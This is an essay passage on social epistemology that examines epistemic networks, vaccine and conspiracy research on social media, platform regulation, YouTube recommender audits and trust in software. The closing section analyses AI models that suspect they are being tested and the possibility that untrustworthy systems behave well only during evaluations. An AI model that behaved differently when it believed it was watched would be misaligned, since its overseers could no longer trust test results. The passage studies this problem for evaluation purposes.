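Sullivan, Sondag, Alfano and colleagues devised a way to measure part of this in *Vulnerability in Social Epistemic Networks*. In their example, Eva has four informants: Steve, Theresa, Ursula and Vera. Much of what the three women tell her comes from Luke, so they are in effect one source, like the neighbours who all repeated the plumber's report.

The score for Eva's position depends on how independent her informants are of each other. Two informants share a source if one person's word could reach both of them, and that person may be one of the two. A shared source's total is the number of steps from that person to one informant plus the number to the other, ignoring routes through Eva. The informants are *m*-independent if no shared source has a total of *m* or less. Luke is one step from both Theresa and Ursula, so his total is 2, and they are 1-independent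 but not 2-independent. Steve shares no source with the others, so he is independent of them at every level.

Eva is an (*m*, *k*)-observer if she has *k* informants who are all *m*-independent of one another. Her structural score, *S*, is the largest product *m* × *k* she can reach, with *m* from 1 to 5 and *k* from 2 to 5. Applied to some variations on her network, the rule gives these scores:

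| Eva's network | Best *m* | Best *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four informants with no common source | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Luke informs three of the four | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The same, plus two new unconnected informants | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Luke informs all four | 1 | 4 | 4 |

If Luke starts talking to Steve, Eva's score drops from 10 to 4, although nothing about Eva has changed. Sullivan and colleagues multiply *S* by *D*, the number of different viewpoints among her informants, to get her overall epistemic position. They count an overall score of 18 or more as high. Eva would reach 18 if she had three 3-independent informants with two viewpoints between them.

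Multiplying by viewpoints has odd results. A parent who hears from three unconnected doctors that vaccines are safe scores 15 (5 × 3 × 1) and falls short. If she instead hears from one doctor and one unconnected campaigner who says that vaccines are poison, she scores 20 (5 × 2 × 2) and passes. Sullivan and colleagues leave reliability out deliberately, because other philosophers have already studied it at length. But without it, a high score is weak evidence that someone will end up believing the truth.

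Sullivan and colleagues tried the measure on Twitter (now X), using tweets about vaccine safety from one week in March 2017. They started with 36,390 accounts and repeatedly removed any with fewer than two retweet links, until they had a connected core of 185. They treated an account as a source for everyone who retweeted it. Only 28 of the 185 accounts (15%) had a high position, while 64 scored zero, which they call dangerously low.

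The second figure is less alarming than it sounds. An account that retweets nobody also scores zero, so the 64 may include doctors who posted only what they knew themselves. The core is also only 0.5% of the accounts the team collected. And as Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge, users may read and think about many things they never retweet. Klein, Cheong and colleagues (2022), in *The wisdom_of_crowds*, have since released free software that computes the measure for much larger networks. The software removes the limit on size, but whoever runs it still has to decide what counts as a link.

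### Vaccine arguments on Twitter

In the companion paper *Can Real Social Epistemic Networks Deliver the Wisdom of Crowds?*, Sullivan, Sondag and colleagues sorted the same 185 accounts by hand and found 91 in favour of vaccines, 93 against and one neutral. They did the same with 888 accounts from March 2018, finding 549 in favour and 327 against. The camps hardly ever retweeted each other. Working back from the team's formula gives about 0.7% of links running between the pro-vaccine accounts and the rest in 2017, and about 1.1% in 2018. Random links would have given roughly half in both years.

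The anti-vaccine accounts also had greater reach. In 2018 they averaged about 17 outgoing retweet links, compared with about six for pro-vaccine accounts. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the importance of the pages linking to them, gave high ranks to both doctors and people spreading misinformation. Sullivan and colleagues had hoped it might pick out good sources.

The separation between the camps is partly a result of the method. If people mostly retweet what they agree with, the two camps would look separate even if their members read each other every day. So the figures are good evidence of whom people amplified, but much weaker evidence of whom they read.

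In *Polarization and trust in the evolution of vaccine discourse on Twitter* (2022), Ojea Quintana, Reimann and colleagues, including Alfano and Klein, studied a far larger network, with roughly 380,000 accounts. They collected about 18 million retweets from the 75 days before and after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. An algorithm for detecting groups with unusually many internal links found five large ones, which the team labelled Democrats, Republicans, Public Health, Antivaxxers and a mixed group called Unorthodox. The Antivaxxers made up about 8% of the accounts but were responsible for about 22% of the retweets.

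Republicans and Antivaxxers were already close before the declaration, as were Democrats and public health organisations, and both alliances grew stronger after it. Ojea Quintana and colleagues also compared the groups' language and used each day's retweets to predict the next day's. They found that the groups responded differently to public health measures, and that this probably helped change how they talked. They conclude that polarization followed a "trust-first" dynamic, in which people chose sides based more on whom they had interacted with before than on shared information and values.

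If this is right, it strongly supports the network explanation. But the team inferred trust from earlier retweets, and people may have retweeted each other because they already shared values. A Republican who retweeted an anti-vaccine activist in January and again in April may have come to trust her, or they may both have disliked government orders all along. Predicting one day's retweets from the previous day's can't show which explanation is right.

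The polarization is better established, because other researchers also found it. According to *The Role of Influential Actors in Fostering the Polarized COVID-19 Vaccine Discourse*, the most influential accounts in Twitter conversations about COVID-19 vaccines belonged to partisans and antivaxxers, not to scientists and medical experts. Mønsted and Lehmann (2022), in *Characterizing polarization in online vaccine discourse*, used a sample of about 60 billion tweets and found that strongly anti-vaccine users often shared material from businesses selling alternative health products. Some sources in these networks therefore had a financial reason to mislead, which nobody could learn from the pattern of links alone.

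### How people reach a conspiracy forum

None of these Twitter studies explains how people came to be where they are in the network. Klein and colleagues studied this question using Reddit comments from 2007 to 2015. They identified 15,370 users who went on to post in r/conspiracy, a forum for conspiracy theories. They paired each one with a user who had started in the same Reddit forum within 24 hours of them but never posted in r/conspiracy. Then they compared what the two groups wrote before the first group began posting in r/conspiracy.

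The future conspiracy posters already used more words about crime (*d* = 0.45), stealing (0.43) and law (0.38) than the comparison group, and fewer about friends (−0.31). Here *d* is the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.45 puts the average future conspiracy poster above about 67% of the comparison group, so the groups overlap a great deal. There was no comparable difference in words about fear or anger, which counts against the idea that it is angry or frightened people who end up in such forums.

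The two groups also posted in different places. In political forums, future conspiracy posters outnumbered the comparison users by 2.4 to 1 and wrote five times as many comments. But within those forums, the two groups' language did not differ significantly on any of the 26 word categories that had separated them overall. In Reddit's most popular general forums, 16 of the 26 still showed a substantial difference. Much, but not all, of the apparent difference between the people was therefore a difference in where they posted. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that the variety of routes into r/conspiracy surprised them, and that the users leaned less to one political side than people might expect.

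Klein and colleagues conclude that people choose communities whose shared interests can then feed a conspiratorial view of the world. They quote the psychologist David Funder's remark that a certain kind of bar may produce fights at closing time, but only a certain kind of person goes there. Self-selection seems the most plausible account of how character and network combine, though the study's design can't prove it. The future conspiracy posters were much more active than the users they were compared with, with a median of 743 comments against 300, and busy users are more likely to post at least once in any forum. The study also leaves out people who believe conspiracy theories but never post about them.

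In *Among Us* (2026), Corso, Russo and colleagues analysed more than 500 million Reddit comments from a ten-year period. They found that users active in conspiracy forums have a distinctive writing style whatever the topic, even in forums about news, humour or hobbies. This adds to the evidence that the people themselves differ, but they may have picked up some of that style in the conspiracy forums.

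## What would make a platform or an automated system trustworthy?

A company has usually chosen many of the posts and videos people see on their way to a conspiracy forum, whichever route they take. Its users can't judge how trustworthy the company is in the way the woman in the river town can judge her neighbour. In *Online trust and distrust*, Alfano and Sullivan (2021) argue that governments should therefore nationalise social media, regulate it heavily or break it up.

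### The argument from monopoly

Their argument has three premises:

1. People evolved to judge trustworthiness mostly face to face, among others whose reputations they can both learn about and affect. Online, these methods are largely useless.
2. Institutions could do the job instead, but someone has to check that the institutions are trustworthy. At present they are mostly corporations such as Facebook and Twitter, with chequered records at best.
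3. Social media is a natural monopoly, and companies like Facebook have shown that they will use their market power unscrupulously.

The first premise is roughly right. The woman can ask around about her neighbour, and if he misleads her she can tell the street, but she can do neither with an anonymous account. But "largely useless" is too strong for people who mostly follow their friends. The problem is also older than the Internet, since few newspaper readers met a reporter. Habgood-Coote, in *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media*, warns that treating social media as uniquely good or uniquely bad for knowledge prevents such useful comparisons.

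The second premise could lead to a regress. If fact-checkers vouch for Facebook, users need a reason to trust the fact-checkers. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* similarly argues that requiring platforms to defer to outside institutions won't help users who already distrust those institutions. The premise is also a reason not to nationalise Facebook, because a government that ran everyone's feed would need checking at least as much as Facebook does.

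The monopoly premise is the weakest. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Water supply is a standard example, because a second set of pipes would be wasteful. Large social networks have a different advantage, which is that people join the network their friends are on. Sullivan and Alfano, in *A normative framework for sharing information online*, give market shares from around 2020: 64.22% for Facebook, 7.05% for Instagram (which Facebook owned), 13.96% for Twitter and 3.79% for YouTube. Three companies therefore had 89% of the market. But YouTube's share is strangely low, given that it had two billion users a month at about that time, according to Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues in *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*. The shares probably measure something other than the time people spend on each site. A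 large share also doesn't show that a monopoly is natural, since a company can get one by buying its rivals, as Facebook bought Instagram.

Since then, TikTok has become a major rival, and in November 2025 a US federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had failed to prove that Meta, Facebook's parent company, held a monopoly in personal social networking. If a newcomer can grow that large, social media as a whole is probably not a natural monopoly. A narrower version of the premise might still hold. Guggenberger (2023) distinguishes four bottlenecks of public discourse (social media, video sharing, search and app stores), and a company could dominate one without the others.

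Even if the premise were true, it wouldn't support all three remedies equally. If users naturally gather on one network, they will tend to gather again after a break-up, so regulation or public ownership would make more sense. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that harmful practices, such as selling user data to advertisers, might remain standard in a less concentrated market. The Mercatus Center's *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* warns, by contrast, that regulating platforms as monopolies could help make them monopolies.

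Alfano and Sullivan could drop the monopoly premise and keep much of their conclusion. Health inspectors visit restaurants even in cities with thousands of them, because diners can't see into the kitchen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media* defends regulation on similar grounds, as a way to give companies incentives to become responsible and trustworthy institutions.

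### Norms for passing things on

Users have responsibilities too. Sullivan and Alfano point out that philosophers usually study a message's source and receiver but neglect the conduit, a person who passes on what someone else said. They describe networks by five properties and suggest what conduits and platforms could do about each.

| Property | What it measures | For conduits | For platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
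| Fidelity | how closely a message matches the original | label satire, or don't share it where people may take it literally | watch for small changes of wording that alter the meaning |
| Velocity | how fast messages travel | wait before sharing, especially breaking news | delay likely rumours while checking them |
| Traceability | how easily a receiver can find the original | look for the source, and think twice if there isn't one | keep a permanent record of how messages spread; police accounts that repost content under new names |
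| Democratization | how many people can send messages | don't give celebrities undue weight; check that experts know this particular subject | disclose how the site amplifies posts |
| Anonymization | how well senders can hide who they are | (no separate norm) | limit pseudonyms, and let a third party trace them after misconduct |

Each of the five can do good or harm. A share button copies the words exactly, but their meaning can still change, as it did with the teenager's joke about bottling the flood. Exact copying may even do harm. Sullivan and Alfano cite research on schools of fish in which less faithful signals stopped false alarms from spreading. Delaying posts could slow a rumour, but it could also slow a wildfire warning.

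Waiting an hour is easy for a conduit, but tracing every claim to its source takes time that few people have. Sullivan and Alfano accept that perhaps only a small number of people can do the job well, in which case a network can't be both fully democratic and epistemically successful. Platforms also make restraint harder by displaying how often others have shared a post. According to research that Sullivan and Alfano cite, people are up to seven times more likely to share something when they see others doing so. They doubt that companies will change such features voluntarily, and conclude that regulation is probably necessary.

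### Voice, response and diversity

A company that wanted to earn the trust of two billion people couldn't laugh and grieve with them as friends do. Announcing its good intentions wouldn't be enough either. Alfano and Huijts cite an experiment by Terwel and colleagues (2009) on carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and burying it). People trusted a company less when it gave environmental arguments for a project than when its arguments fitted the motives they already attributed to it.

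Alfano and Huijts recommend three indirect signals. Voice means giving the people affected a real part in decisions. Response means giving them honest, timely and respectful information about what they want to know, which may differ from what the company wants to tell them. Diversity means having different kinds of people at every level of an institution, especially the top, so that outsiders can point to someone with power who understands their situation.

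The best evidence is for voice, meaning a say in decisions. In three further studies, Terwel and colleagues (2010) varied who had a say in a decision about carbon storage. Respondents trusted the decision-makers more when both industry and environmental groups had a say than when neither did. Giving only one of them a say didn't raise trust, even when it was the environmental groups, whom people trusted. Adding the public raised trust further. Including opposing groups together seems to reassure people in a way that including one trusted group doesn't. Similarly, Ter Mors and colleagues (2010) found that respondents rated information more highly when they thought an oil company and an environmental group had produced it together.

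These experiments measured whether people trusted the decision-makers, not whether the decision-makers deserved that trust. A sham consultation could produce the same result until people discovered it was a sham. Alfano and Huijts recognise this danger and say they want trust to be warranted, not as high as possible.

They also defend distrust, particularly among groups that institutions have neglected or betrayed. They think distrust is reasonable when authorities consult people after deciding, choose experts who agree with them, dismiss fears and values, provide information too late, or frame the debate so that only specialists can take part. Several of these complaints arose over a plan to store carbon dioxide under the Dutch town of Barendrecht. Critics claimed that a professor's unfavourable report had been kept from the decision-makers, and residents' fears about genuine risks were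 dismissed as irrational. The public received information endorsed by several parties only late in the project.

Applying Alfano and Huijts's three signals to a recommender system, the software that chooses what a site shows each user next, takes some extrapolation because they were writing about energy. Voice would require a video site to let viewers, video makers and critics influence what the system aims for, such as accuracy or time spent watching, and some decisions would have to change as a result. Response would require the site to answer "why am I seeing this?" truthfully and let independent researchers check the answer. Diversity is harder because no board can be as varied as two billion people, but it could include a few people who have had to deal with the results, such as a teacher or a doctor. A richly trustworthy company would also make its limits clear, perhaps by telling viewers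 not to rely on its recommendations for medical advice.

### What YouTube recommended

Alfano and Klein have studied YouTube's recommender system directly, with Amir Ebrahimi Fard, Adam Carter and Peter Clutton. Critics had accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extremism by favouring videos that people would watch to the end, which let it show more advertisements. Alfano and colleagues call this kind of influence "technological seduction". When a system predicts what people want, its suggestions in effect carry the message "I know what you're thinking", and people may come to accept those suggestions as their own.

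In August and September 2019 the team ran a program that imitated a completely passive viewer. They chose six topics and five search terms for each. The program took the top five results of each search, then the top five recommendations from each of those videos, and so on for five layers. This produced 3,905 entries per search term (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), or 117,150 in total, many of them duplicates. Three people then rated each topic's 100 most-recommended videos. A video scored 1 if it contained no conspiracy theory, 2 if it claimed that powerful forces were influencing its subject, and 3 if it claimed that they were also distorting the evidence.

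Among the videos still available, the share that scored 2 or 3 was 47.5% for "gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro, 11.5% for natural foods, 9.6% for firearms, 7.2% for fitness, 3.4% for martial arts and 3.0% for tiny houses. Before collecting the data, the team had correctly predicted which topics would have the highest and lowest shares.

The striking figure for gurus combines mild claims with severe ones, and a sober documentary about tobacco lobbying could earn a 2. Agreement between the raters was only moderate (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.445, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The study had no neutral baseline, so it can't show that YouTube promoted more conspiracy theories than another system would have. The account it used also had no viewing history. Alfano and colleagues say they have shown only how a viewer could reach such material, not that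 real viewers do.

Later audits disagree. Some of those covered in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) found more recommendations from extremist or conspiratorial channels, while others found that recommendations steered users towards moderate content. According to a *Systematic review* of research on YouTube and problematic content, most studies ignored personalisation, as the 2019 study did.

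Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, dealt with both problems. For each of 125 real users, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three followed recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, especially when the real user watched a lot of far-right material. This is good evidence about partisanship on YouTube in the early 2020s, but it doesn't refute the 2019 study, which measured conspiracy theories around the time YouTube was changing its system.

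An average can also hide bad results for particular users. ISD's *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* describes a 2024 test with accounts that imitated teenagers and watched for an average of 19 minutes a day over five days. YouTube recommended some misogynistic videos to these accounts and some videos about self-harm and suicide.

The system may also draw on what people do on other sites. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) used automated browsers to visit news articles outside YouTube. YouTube's recommendations then became slightly more similar to known false claims, but only in a browser that allowed tracking. The increase was 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and a video debunking a claim might be as similar to the claim as a video promoting it.

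What people watch depends on which videos get made as well as which are recommended. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, combined a year of viewing histories with surveys at the start and end. They compared 52 people who had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action with 286 whose views had hardly changed. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. But that group's exposure to both fell during the year, which fits poorly with the idea that the videos drove the change. Chandio and Nithyanand also found that what channels produce mostly drives what people watch. If so, a company that wants to be trustworthy has to consider what it pays people to make as well as what it recommends.

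### Can software be trusted, or only relied on?

Jones wrote her conditions for trustworthiness with people in mind. A company has staff who can care whether its users come to harm, but its recommender system is software, so applying her conditions to it goes beyond what she claims.

Her first condition is competence in the relevant field. A system may be excellent at predicting which videos people will finish. But if the woman in the river town searches to find out whether flood water is safe for babies, she is counting on it for accurate advice, which is a different skill.

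Next, the system would have to treat the fact that she is counting on it as a compelling reason to help. Suppose she and a bored teenager click on the same videos. A system that uses only their clicks will treat them identically, whether or not she depends on it. A chatbot comes closer, because she can tell it that the water is for a newborn, and it may answer more cautiously. But a smoke alarm also changes its output when the facts change, and nobody thinks it acts for reasons. Jones's definition doesn't settle whether acting for a reason takes a mind. Some philosophers would say it does, and others that it is nothing more than a sufficiently rich and consistent pattern of responses.

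Rich trustworthiness also requires being willing and able to signal one's strengths and limits. Software can have this ability. For example, if a chatbot gives a hundred answers and reports 90% confidence in each, someone can check whether about ninety are right. Willingness is harder to attribute to software, though the company behind it can be willing or unwilling to build such a signal.

Companies raise a similar problem. In a footnote, Alfano and colleagues presume that YouTube, as a large corporation, has no beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with Alfano and Huijts's claim that corporations can be trustworthy, because being trustworthy involves treating someone's dependence as a reason, which seems to require a mental state too. Perhaps a company can respond to reasons through its employees and rules, as when an engineer reads a complaint and gets an automated system changed. The system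 itself has no people within it who could respond to reasons on its behalf.

This suggests that trusting software means trusting its makers. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen attributes a similar view to Sanford Goldberg, on which someone who feels betrayed by an iPhone is really holding its makers to account. Nguyen objects that people can build machine-learning systems they don't fully understand, and that trust in a thing can depend on its history. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, whatever its manufacturer intended.

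Nguyen instead proposes a second form of trust, alongside the kind people place in one another. It is an unquestioning attitude, in which people rely on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. People trust the ground or an online calendar in this way. When it fails, they feel betrayed, much as they do when their own memory fails, because they had made it part of how they think and act. *Trust and distributed epistemic labor* (Miller and Freiman, 2020) describes both the common view that nobody can genuinely trust an artefact and the opposing view that people can.

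On Jones's definition, people can rely on a recommender system and can trust or distrust the company that runs it. Whether they can trust or distrust a chatbot remains an open question. Nguyen's point still matters, because people can stop questioning a system that has done nothing to deserve their confidence.

Jeroen de Ridder contributed *Algorithm-Based Illusions of Understanding* to the 2019 exchange. His later summary, *Online Illusions of Understanding*, lists four tasks that people hand over to online platforms: asking good questions, choosing how to answer them, judging the evidence and deciding when to stop. For example, Google completed "Why are professors" with "lazy", "overpaid" and "weird" because those were common searches. An endless feed gives people no cue to stop reading. People may feel that they have done their research when they have mostly followed what was popular.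 De Ridder thinks better design, business incentives, laws and user skills could reduce the problem.

### When a model suspects a test

People can't question everything, so they need some evidence about when to stop questioning. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's outputs may be too demanding, because human science never removes all uncertainty either. That seems right, but people depend more on tests of how a system behaves when they can see less of how it works.

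Passing a test is good evidence that a system is trustworthy only if untrustworthy systems usually fail it. Suppose half of all systems are safe, safe ones pass 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that a system is safe from 50% to 83%. If unsafe systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, so that 90% of them pass, a pass raises the chance only to 51%.

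Some recent models produce text expressing suspicion that they are being tested. Suppose a model does so in 95% of cases during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

That figure would make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence, because testers couldn't easily rule out that the model's suspicion made a difference. It wouldn't show that the model was hiding anything or would have behaved differently if it had suspected nothing, just as a careful driver who spots a police car may have been keeping to the speed limit anyway. Bad behaviour would be at least as informative as before, since the model would have misbehaved while suspecting that someone was watching.

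Testers could compare the cases in which the model raised the possibility with those in which it didn't, but at a rate of 95%, only 25 of 500 cases would fall in the second group. They could also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, if the company were willing to share its records of that use.
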